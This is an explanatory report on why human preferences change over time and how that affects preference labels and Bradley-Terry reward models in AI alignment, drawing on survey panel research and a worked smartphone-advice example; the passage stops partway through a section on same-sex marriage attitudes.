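# Why human preferences change over time, and what that means for preference data used in AI alignment

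## What a preference label records and what can make it change

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time and in given circumstances. Preferences change as people age, have children, lose jobs, move house and listen to one another. This matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, because much of that effort relies on records of what people preferred. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that "human values" is a notoriously imprecise term. One prominent way to make it precise is to define values as preferences, so developers ask people which of two AI outputs is better and train systems on the answers.

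Each recorded answer is a preference label, and the person who gives it is a rater, or annotator. Value data is a broader term for any collection of labels, ratings or survey answers that someone takes as evidence of what people value. A developer can use such data for years, during which a population's answers to the same question may shift. This report calls a lasting shift "drift". Whether old labels still hold depends on whether the answers have shifted and why.

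### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard way to train on labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. First, the developer takes a language model that can only continue a text and trains it on good examples until it answers questions. Second, the developer collects labels and uses them to fit a reward model, usually a copy of the question-answering model with a small extra layer. The reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, which estimates how good people would find the reply. Third, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI established this method in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner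 of ChatGPT. Developers have since added training stages for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but they still use labels for questions without a checkable answer, such as which of two explanations is clearer.

To produce a preference label, a rater reads a prompt and two replies side by side and marks the better reply, often on a graded scale. Anthropic's early interface had eight points, from "A is far better" to "B is far better", with no option for a tie. Most developers discard the grades and keep only which reply the rater preferred. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual entry in a preference dataset as a triple of the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected reply.

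That triple leaves out a lot. "Preferred" means only better than the other reply on the screen, and both may be wrong. Raters judge under instructions, in a cultural setting, with limited time, and sometimes without being sure what the prompt means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that two reasonable raters may disagree. The raters are also a particular group of people. Lambert says that professional workforces produce the labels for the most popular models, and thinks the effect of that workplace on the data should be discussed more openly. It is also unclear whether raters apply the developer's instructions or their own values.

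The triple has no date either, although the labels are collected over a short period. According to Lambert, a typical purchase of human labels runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and one of the smaller contracts costs around $500,000. Many teams avoid this expense by downloading a finished reward model. That model was trained on someone else's labels, and the teams can't tell from its scores how old those labels are.

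### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths imperfectly. For two replies A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

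$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. It equals one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above the other.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1 and $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. This means the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose A. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts.

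The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Each label carries a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the case above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so less expected choices change the scores more. If one pair has many labels and nothing else constrains the scores, the predicted probability of choosing A ends up equal to the share of raters who chose A.

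That share can be interpreted in different ways. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats labels as samples from a population's preferences, which is the natural reading if the raters represent that population, but often they do not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". It yields one score that depends on whom the developer sampled and on how the fitting procedure weighs their disagreements.

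The standard version of the model used in RLHF has no term for time, although statisticians have built versions that do. A label from 2022 and a label from last week count equally, and if they conflict, the fitting procedure treats the conflict as noise around one fixed quantity. Lambert traces the omission to the origins of reinforcement learning in control engineering, where the reward for a given action in a given state is fixed. Human preferences, by contrast, "constantly drift". In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert adds that they drift during labelling as well as after it, and calls this instability a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

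Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They write that aligning a system with a person's "rewards" assumes that preferences are static, complete (the person can rank any two options), independent of context and independent of other people. The share of raters who choose a reply can fall because any one of these assumptions is wrong, not only the first.

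Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. It uses the same underlying formula, which has no term for when a preference was recorded.

### Wanting, choosing and saying

So far this report has used "prefer" in several senses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list three common meanings: a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, and an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. In a 1977 passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), the economist Amartya Sen complained that economists expected a single ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe their actual choices. For preference labels, the most important distinction is between what people want, what they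 choose and what they say.

What people say they prefer can easily differ from what they choose. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* describes a hypothetical person who professes a love of classical music but whose streaming account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. Economists call the ranking implied by a person's choices their revealed preference, and many trust it more than what the person says.

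But choices can mislead too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness. If there is an orange beside the apple, she takes the apple. An observer who saw only her choices would see her choose nothing over the apple in one case and the apple over nothing in the other, though her liking for apples need not have changed. Choices also can't reveal preferences between options that nobody gets to choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another, so learning those preferences requires asking people.

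Philosophers disagree about what a person's answer to a preference question is evidence of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two interpretations: the answer may be a report on the speaker's own mind, to which the speaker has privileged access, or it may be one more piece of behaviour, like buying or clicking. Some psychologists hold that people often construct an overall preference only when asked for it, influenced by the wording and the setting. In those cases, the answer doesn't report a settled preference that the person already had.

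A preference label records a stated preference, which is what a person says they prefer when asked and may differ from what they choose or privately want. It is unusual among stated preferences because the rater is often judging a reply to someone else's question and is not affected by the result. Some products collect evidence closer to choice, such as how long a user stays on a page or whether they ask the same question again. These signals have problems too, and developers should not pool them with labels because they measure different things. A person's wants, choices and statements can change at different times or in opposite directions.

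### The smartphone question

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A parent tells a chatbot that their 12-year-old wants a smartphone and asks whether to agree. A permissive reply recommends saying yes and setting some rules, and a restrictive reply recommends waiting a few years. In 2022, a developer shows both replies to raters, and 64% prefer the permissive one. In 2026, the developer repeats the exercise with the same prompt, replies and instructions, and 58% prefer the permissive one.

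The example assumes that someone thought to keep one question unchanged from 2022 to 2026, which is rare in practice. Developers want labels on what their current model writes, so each round of collection normally uses new replies, and raters in 2026 would be comparing different texts from those used in 2022.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the permissive reply's lead in reward shrinks from about 0.575 to about 0.323. A developer who pools equal numbers of labels from both years gets a lead of about 0.447, which corresponds to a share of 61% and matches neither year's share.

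The drop is modest for this one pair. The permissive reply wins in both years, so a system trained on either set of labels would lean towards it, though slightly less strongly with the newer set. Two more drops of the same size would take the share to 46% and reverse the ranking. A reward model from 2022 would then steer the chatbot towards the advice that most raters reject.

At least five things could lie behind the fall, separately or in combination:

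- Many raters had no firm view, and their answers would have varied from one week to the next in either year.
- The raters of 2026 are different people, perhaps with more parents of young children among them, and would have leaned towards the restrictive reply in 2022 as well.
- Circumstances changed, for instance because local schools banned phones, so that a smartphone is now of less use to a 12-year-old.
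- Other people influenced the raters, who either came to share a growing disapproval of early smartphones or learned to voice it.
- AI systems changed the raters, some of whom had spent the years in between asking chatbots for advice about their children.

Each of these calls for a different response from the developer. If the answers were unstable all along, there is no new opinion to follow, and retraining on the 2026 labels would replace one set of arbitrary answers with another. If the pool of raters changed, the developer should correct the mix of raters, and may find that the 2022 labels are as good as the new ones. If a phone ban in schools changed the answers, the old labels were sound for the conditions in which raters gave them, and could become sound again if the schools lifted the ban. The developer then needs new labels now and a record of the conditions behind both sets.

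Social influence can change the labels raters give without changing what they believe. Raters who have changed their minds and raters who are hiding their disagreement give the same labels, but a chatbot that follows the second group may give parents advice that few people privately believe. Influence from AI is the most awkward case for a developer, because the new labels may partly reflect the advice of earlier chatbots, including the developer's own. Training on those labels would pass that influence on to the next model, whose users may include the next round's raters.

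A developer who mistakes a change of raters for a change of mind will retrain the system to follow a change in preferences that didn't happen, while one who dismisses a real change as noise will leave the system giving parents in 2026 the advice that suited parents in 2022. The developer can't tell which mistake is the greater danger from the two percentages, or from a file of prompts, preferred replies and rejected replies. The developer first needs to know how often the same rater gives a different answer to the same question a few days later, and then who answered, when, and under what conditions.

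## Measuring how much answers vary when nothing has changed

In the smartphone example, 64% of raters preferred the permissive reply in 2022. That figure could come from either of two different groups. In the first, 64 raters in 100 firmly favour the permissive reply, 36 firmly favour the restrictive one, and all would answer the same way next week. In the second, every rater is torn and has a 64% chance of choosing the permissive reply on any given day. If a developer asked the second group again a few days later, about 46% would give a different answer, though nothing in their lives or views had changed.

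A file with one label from each rater looks the same for both groups. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask the same people the same question twice, close enough together that few can have changed their minds. The share of answers that differ is the noise floor. If a third of raters switch within a week, finding that a third have switched after four years is no sign of drift. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a mathematical study of how to check raters' work, points out that a repeat compares a rater with themselves, so disagreements between people don't affect the result. A rater who picks at random between two options will match their own earlier label half the time.

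*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind on chatbot replies. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. In 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), they preferred the same reply as before. Choices first marked "much better" held 74% of the time, and those marked "slightly better" held 59% of the time. Some of the other 24 comparisons may have been changes to "about the same", the scale's middle option, rather than reversals. The researchers then tested their reward model only on the "much better" labels. Most developers discard these strength ratings, so they can't select labels this way.

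How much answers vary on a repeat depends heavily on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two replies were, and their ratings stayed highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Yet different raters agreed only weakly with one another about similarity of meaning. AI judges also give inconsistent answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two of them compare the same pairs repeatedly and found that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. On one reasoning question, a judge's flip rate reached 56%.

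### Answers people make up when asked

One explanation for a high noise floor is that many people have no answer until someone asks. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had chosen by coin toss.

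The interviews were about two years apart, long enough for people to change their minds, so the low figure doesn't prove that people lacked real opinions. Converse got better evidence by comparing all three interviews. If opinions had shifted gradually, a person's second answer should have predicted their third better than their first answer did, because less time had passed. But the first answer generally predicted the third just as well.

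Converse therefore proposed a "black and white" model of the public, in which some people hold a fixed opinion on an issue and everyone else answers at random. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted other issues less well, and Converse supposed that a small third group had really changed sides on those. Under the model, if 13 people in 20 give the same answer in two interviews, only 6 of the 20 hold a fixed opinion. The other 14 answer at random, and 7 of them match their earlier answer by chance. Researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. They are hard to spot one person at a time, because a quarter of the people who answer a two-option question at random will give the same answer in all three interviews.

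The answers may have varied just because the questions were badly worded. Converse replied that people who had raised the issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions. This only partly answers the objection, since people who follow an issue may also be better at guessing what a vague question means.

Other inconsistencies are predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the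 173 students, 127 (73%) set a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

Random error would produce reversals in both directions. In 42.5% of responses in this experiment, students chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, and in only 3.1% did they do the opposite. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested a model in which each student has one true preference and sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. If $p$ is the share of true preferences for the safer bet, fitting the data would require $p(1-p)$ to equal 0.295, which is impossible because $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 0.25.

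They argue that the reversals happen because people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting down too little, while a side-by-side choice gives them no such starting point. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. A developer could therefore create an apparent change in preferences by collecting side-by-side comparisons in 2022 and scores for single replies in 2026. Repeating either format within a week wouldn't expose the problem, because the same bias would be present both times.

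According to query theory, a later account from psychology, people may construct a preference on the spot by asking themselves a series of questions. The earlier questions bring more reasons to mind and can crowd out reasons the later ones would have raised. Sellers think first about why an object is worth having and buyers about why it isn't, which would explain why sellers ask for more than buyers offer. In experiments, the gap shrank or disappeared when people had to consider the reasons in the opposite order. A rater judging the smartphone replies might think first of a child stranded at a bus stop one day, and of a child awake at midnight the next. The two labels could differ even though the rater cares about both problems throughout.

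### Whether practice settles an answer

A rival view is that people have stable preferences but need practice or reflection to find them, so their later answers deserve more trust than their first. Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment gives this view some support. Fourteen students made each choice and set each price three times, with real money at stake, and 11 of them still produced the predicted reversals. When the experimenter pointed out the inconsistency, six of the 11 revised their answers after a little persuasion. Three more did so after learning how a trader could exploit their answers to take their points. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings. But the experimenter became more directive with students who held out, so some may have given in to pressure rather than discovered what they preferred.

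Answers should settle over repeated sessions if practice uncovers a preference, but keep varying if people build each answer afresh. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected relevant data in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' left-right positions so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

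Of 1,410 recruits, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The researchers recorded how often each person departed from their own most common answer to a repeated pair. The average was between 6% and 20%, and it was higher for pairs with more trade-offs between the patients and among people who weighed more features. These figures may understate the instability. Someone who tossed a coin for all six answers to a pair would depart from their most common answer only about 34% of the time, because whichever side came up more often would count as the most common answer.

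Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often that person's models made the same predictions. Agreement tended to fall as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). This resembles Converse's comparison of three interviews. If the variation were all noise, sessions two days apart would disagree as much as sessions eight days apart, so the slight decline suggests that a little of it came from changing preferences.

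They then sorted participants into four types, according to whether their repeated answers and their fitted models were stable:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, after starting with a more complex approach |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
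| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept weighing many features, but shifted the weight among them |

The researchers split participants at the median on each measure, so about half count as unstable no matter how consistent the whole group was. The first two types simplified their decisions with practice, as the rival view predicts. But Keswani and colleagues point out that fatigue could produce the same pattern, since a tired participant may also fall back on one favourite feature. The other two types showed little sign of settling within the study. They may have needed more practice, or preferred to treat each case on its own. Choices alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so a developer deciding which of two conflicting answers should count would also need to know people's reasons.

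Instability also made people harder to predict. For models trained on one person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable type than for the most stable. For a language model trained on everyone's pooled choices, the gap was 5 points, though that model did worse than the individual models for all four types. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because if a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that has learned that answer perfectly will still be wrong 20% of the time. But in three of four tests, errors for the least stable type also grew with the number of questions since training, which a constant level of noise can't explain.

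The study is good evidence of how much answers vary over a week. Even the participants who finished all five sessions took only about eight days on average, so it can't show how much moral views change over years. Two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not reach three valid sessions, and only 132 people completed five. If the people who stayed were more conscientious than those who left, the true noise floor is higher. The participants were also members of the public judging imaginary patients, and medical professionals might answer more consistently.

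### Inconsistent ratings in two preference datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in data collected for AI alignment. They note that the most widely used datasets rarely have one person rate the same output twice, so they chose two that allow some comparison. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains US raters' scores, from 0 to 100, for how harmful a user's request is. These scores are less like the usual preference label because they rate requests rather than replies.

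The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same rater and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found this in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and in 240 of 673 (36%) in the harm ratings. These rates depend on how one counts, and an appendix gives 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger pool of pairs. In the harm ratings, some of the paired requests also differed in ways that could justify different scores. Where Ghafouri and colleagues judged two requests to be equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

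For a closer look, they took 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had scored an identical prompt and reply at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases into four classes by judging what could have caused the gap:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases):** the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. One rater scored the same friendly answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- **Constructed preferences (14 cases):** the reply could seem good or bad depending on what the rater had in mind. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other.
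- **Measurement artefacts (4 cases):** the rater probably misread something or misunderstood the task. One gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.
- **Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case):** the rater seemed to have a real view that had not yet settled.

These proportions can't be generalized to all preference labels, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also inferred the causes partly from the content, classing all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about such exchanges. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

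The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. This claim uses a different measure of inconsistency, based on how much a rater's scores vary across requests on the same theme, such as privacy, compared with how much they vary overall. A rater who separates mild requests from severe ones could count as inconsistent on this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the majority verdict flipped for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. It may combine the two, though only the first measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

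The simulation shows that the effects of inconsistency don't always average out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so choosing which raters to keep affects how strict the verdicts are. The simulation doesn't show that stricter verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

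### Correcting for the noise floor

A developer who knows the noise floor can estimate how many people really changed. Suppose each rater has a usual answer to a question with two options and departs from it with probability $e$, independently each time. If the usual answer stays the same, two recorded answers will differ only when exactly one of them is a departure. This can happen in two ways, each with probability $e(1-e)$, so the noise floor is

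$$f = 2e(1-e)$$

With an error rate of 10%, $f$ is 0.18, so nearly one in five repeated answers will differ even though nobody has changed. Keswani and colleagues report 6–20%, which corresponds to $e$ rather than $f$ and gives a noise floor of roughly 11–32%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that 32% of choices did not hold after three days, which matches the top of that range. For someone who answers at random, both $e$ and $f$ are one half.

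Now let $c$ be the share of people whose usual answer really changed between two dates. People who didn't change still appear to have changed with probability $f$. People who did change appear to have changed unless exactly one of their answers was an error, so they show up with probability $1-f$. The observed rate of changed answers is therefore

$$(1-c)f + c(1-f) = f + c(1-2f)$$

Rearranging gives $c = (\text{observed} - f)/(1-2f)$. Suppose the same raters answered the smartphone question in 2022 and 2026, 25% of them gave different answers, and the error rate was 10%. Then $c$ is (0.25 − 0.18)/0.64, or about 11%. Simply subtracting the noise floor would give 7%, which is too low because errors also hide some real changes.

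The average can't replace this calculation, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If 25% of raters changed their answers and the share fell from 64% to 58%, then 15.5% of raters would have switched to the restrictive reply and 9.5% to the permissive one. Had 12.5% switched each way, the share would have stayed at 64%, and a developer who watched only the average would have concluded that nothing had changed. Errors also pull the average towards 50%. With a 10% error rate, recorded shares of 64% and 58% imply true shares of 67.5% and 60%. Since 11% of raters really changed and the true share fell by 7.5 points, about 9% of raters moved towards the restrictive reply and about 2% moved the other way.

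Small errors in the inputs change this estimate a lot. With 200 raters, sampling error alone gives the observed 25% a margin of about 6 percentage points, so $c$ could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. If the error rate $e$ is really 12%, $c$ drops to about 7%. As $f$ approaches one half, $1-2f$ approaches zero and the answers carry almost no information about change.

Raters also differ in how erratic they are. If 30% of people never change their answers and 70% toss a coin, as in Converse's model, the average error rate is 35%. Putting that average into the formula gives a noise floor of about 46%, but the true floor is 35%. Measuring $f$ directly by repeating questions is therefore safer than calculating it from an average error rate. Even then, the correction assumes that the people who really changed are no more erratic than everyone else.

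The method also fails if errors are not independent. If the errors in a rater's two answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the noise floor becomes

$$f = 2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$$

With $e$ at 10% and $\rho$ at one half, the noise floor falls from 18% to 9%. This can happen when raters remember what they said a few days earlier and repeat it, mistakes included. Four years later they will have forgotten, so the noise floor is 18%. A developer who uses the 9% measured over a few days will conclude that about 20% of raters really changed, when the right figure is 11%.

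The developer can also overestimate the noise floor. Some raters may misread the instructions the same way in 2022 and 2026, so their errors match. If the developer estimates $e$ by checking labels against an expert's and assumes that errors in the two years are independent, it will mistake real changes for noise.

Raters can also share errors. A new screen layout in 2026 might draw attention to the risks listed in the restrictive reply and lead many raters to choose that reply. Repeating the test a week later with the same layout would produce the same answers, so the noise floor would look low, and the formula would count the layout's effect as a change of mind.

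## Separating changed minds from a changed group of respondents

Correcting for the noise floor works when the same raters answer in both years. A developer who buys labels in 2022 and again in 2026 may well get different raters, and then the average can move even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose younger adults made up 60% of the raters who judged the smartphone replies in 2022, but only 40% in 2026:

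| Raters | Share of pool, 2022 | Prefer permissive reply, 2022 | Share of pool, 2026 | Prefer permissive reply, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 60% | 80% | 40% | 82% |
| Older | 40% | 40% | 60% | 42% |
| All | 100% | 64% | 100% | 58% |

Support for the permissive reply rose 2 percentage points in both age groups but fell 6 points overall. Older raters, whose support is 40 points lower, replaced younger ones in a fifth of the pool. That replacement lowered overall support by 8 points (a fifth of 40), and the rise within the groups offset 2 of them. A developer who saw only the totals would make the chatbot more restrictive, even though both groups had become more permissive.

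A composition effect is a change in the average caused by a change in who answers. A data vendor can cause one by cutting its pay or recruiting in a different city. In a whole country, it happens continuously as older people die and younger people reach adulthood. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same span of years. A shift caused by a vendor's new recruits is not evidence that the chatbot's users want anything different, but cohort replacement does change what a country's adults prefer, even if each of them keeps the same opinion for life.

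The 2-point gains within the age groups don't prove that anyone changed their mind either, since the younger raters of 2026 and 2022 are different people. To see individuals change, researchers need a panel, a group of people who are questioned repeatedly.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

Sociologists have two main accounts of how a population's opinions shift. According to the settled dispositions account, people form their views early and keep them, so public opinion moves mostly through cohort replacement. According to the active updating account, people go on revising their views throughout life, and each revision becomes the starting point for the next. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wrote each account as an equation for the answer $y$ that person $i$ gives at time $t$:

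$$\text{Settled dispositions: } y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}$$

$$\text{Active updating: } y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

Here $U_i$ is the person's fixed baseline and $v_{it}$ is whatever influenced the answer on that occasion, such as a news story or a misread question. The effect of $v_{it}$ is gone by the next interview under settled dispositions but lasts under active updating.

Two interviews can't separate the accounts, because both allow people to answer differently the second time. A third interview can. Take someone who answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale. If people update, the best guess for the third answer is 4, the most recent one. If they have a fixed baseline, the best guess is 3, the average of the two. Converse's comparison of three interviews rested on the same logic, which Kiley and Vaisey turned into one equation:

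$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \varphi\beta\, y_{i2} + (1-\varphi)\beta\, y_{i1}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and is close to 0 if people answer at random. The share of that prediction that comes from the second answer is $\varphi$, which equals 0.5 if people return to a baseline and rises towards 1 if their changes last. "Settled" is slightly misleading, since a person who tosses a coin at every interview also fits the model in which people return to a baseline.

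Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC has run among American adults since 1972. The GSS normally draws a new sample each time, but between 2006 and 2014 it also followed three panels, interviewing each three times over four years. For 75 of the questions, about 40%, the data gave no evidence that $\varphi$ differed from 0.5. Most of the 183 estimates lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

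One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched answers between the first and second interviews. If all of those switches had been temporary, about half, or 129 people, would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. Eighteen is probably too low, for the same reason that subtracting the noise floor gives too low an estimate. If 37 people had really changed their minds and the other 220 had split evenly, 147 would also have repeated their new answer. But even 37 is under 2% of the sample, and this question showed more updating than three-quarters of the others.

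The method may miss some change for two reasons. Random errors in the answers pull $\varphi$ towards 0.5. And if every respondent moved the same distance in the same direction, the constant $\alpha$ would absorb the whole shift, leaving $\varphi$ unchanged. So the results are good evidence that few Americans made lasting changes relative to one another, but weaker evidence that they didn't all move together.

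Some questions did show more updating. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. People who switched political party, started going to church or bought a gun tended to stick with the change, perhaps because friends, institutions or the gun itself helped to sustain it. Adults under about 30 updated more than older people on questions such as whether most people can be trusted, though for most questions age made no consistent difference.

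Later work has mostly supported the finding of stability. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) tested more than 500 GSS questions with a different statistical method and found even stronger evidence for settled dispositions. A NORC report on 276 questions that the GSS had repeated for at least 20 years found stronger trends by year of birth than by year of survey.

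The main objection is that four years is a short time, so a four-year panel catches few people in the middle of a major life transition. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to evidence from longer panels that attitudes change after such transitions, and uses six long-running panels to fit a model that allows for both early formation and later change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have reached conflicting conclusions because they ran a "tournament of models" over whether people change, when they should have measured how much. It proposes measuring the share of the lasting differences in panel answers that comes from people changing over time.

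None of these surveys asked about chatbot replies. Raters' views on children's smartphones might be as stable as most views on abortion, or as changeable as views on gay rights were between 2006 and 2014. They might also change when a rater has a child. A developer would need to survey the same panel of raters repeatedly to find out.

### Same-sex marriage in the United States

Few American attitudes have changed as much as support for same-sex marriage. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared 483 attitudes in the GSS and found that the average one moved by 0.34 percentage points a year. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76. The polling company Gallup has asked a similar question since 1996:

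| Year | GSS | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 11.8% | |
| 1996 | | 27% |
| 2008 | 39%* | 40% |
| 2016 | 59.2%* | 61% |
| 2018 | 67.6%* | 67% |
| 2021 | 64.4% | 70% |
| 2022 | 67.5% | 71% |
| 2025 | | 68% |
| 2026 | | 65% |

The asterisks mark an accidental change in the GSS's wording. The survey asks people whether they agree that same-sex couples "should have the right to marry", but from 2006 to 2018 it left out the word "should". Rosenfeld (2023), in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*, notes that after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, a person could agree that couples have the right while believing they shouldn't. The GSS restored the word in 2021, but by then the pandemic had forced it to replace most face-to-face interviews with online and telephone ones. The fall from 67.6% to 64.4% could therefore come from the wording, the method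 or a change of opinion. NORC's *What is New About the 2024 GSS Release 3a* gives a general warning that changes in the 2021, 2022 and 2024 data may reflect the new methods. The same warning applies to the latest GSS figure, which is 63% according to an Associated Press analysis that Florida Politics published in 2025.

The long rise holds up despite these problems, since Rosenfeld still finds an increase of 1.67 points a year using only the original wording. The missing word matters more for Kiley and Vaisey, whose panels all fall within the affected years. Some of the lasting change they found on marriage may reflect respondents learning that the law had changed rather than changing their own views. But the wording of their other gay-rights questions stayed the same, and answers to those showed lasting change too.

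Gallup's series has a similar weakness. In May 2004, 42% of respondents supported same-sex marriage when asked right after other questions about gay and lesbian rights. That July, 32% did when asked without those questions first. Question order is more likely to explain a 10-point drop in two months than many people changing their minds, and Gallup (2026) lists the two kinds of poll separately.

The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports that support among Americans born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 17% in 2003 to 31% in 2013. No young people could join that group, and deaths alone could have produced the rise only if 45% of the group had died within the decade, all of them opponents. This suggests that some members changed their minds. Support among those born after 1980 rose from 51% to 70%, but this is harder to interpret because new adults kept joining the group.

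In the same figures, the younger group was 34 points more supportive than the older one in 2003. If newcomers replaced 2% of adults each year, which is a generous assumption, cohort replacement would have raised the national average by about 0.7 points a year, less than half the rate Rosenfeld measured. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, also conclude that opinion moved too fast for cohort replacement to be the only cause.

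Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, estimated the two parts directly. They used a related GSS question that goes back further, on whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller fitted a regression that predicts this answer from a person's year of birth and the year of the survey. Multiplying the survey-year coefficient by the length of the period gives the change within cohorts. Multiplying the birth-year coefficient by the change in respondents' average birth year gives the part due to cohort replacement. In percentage points, they found:

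| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

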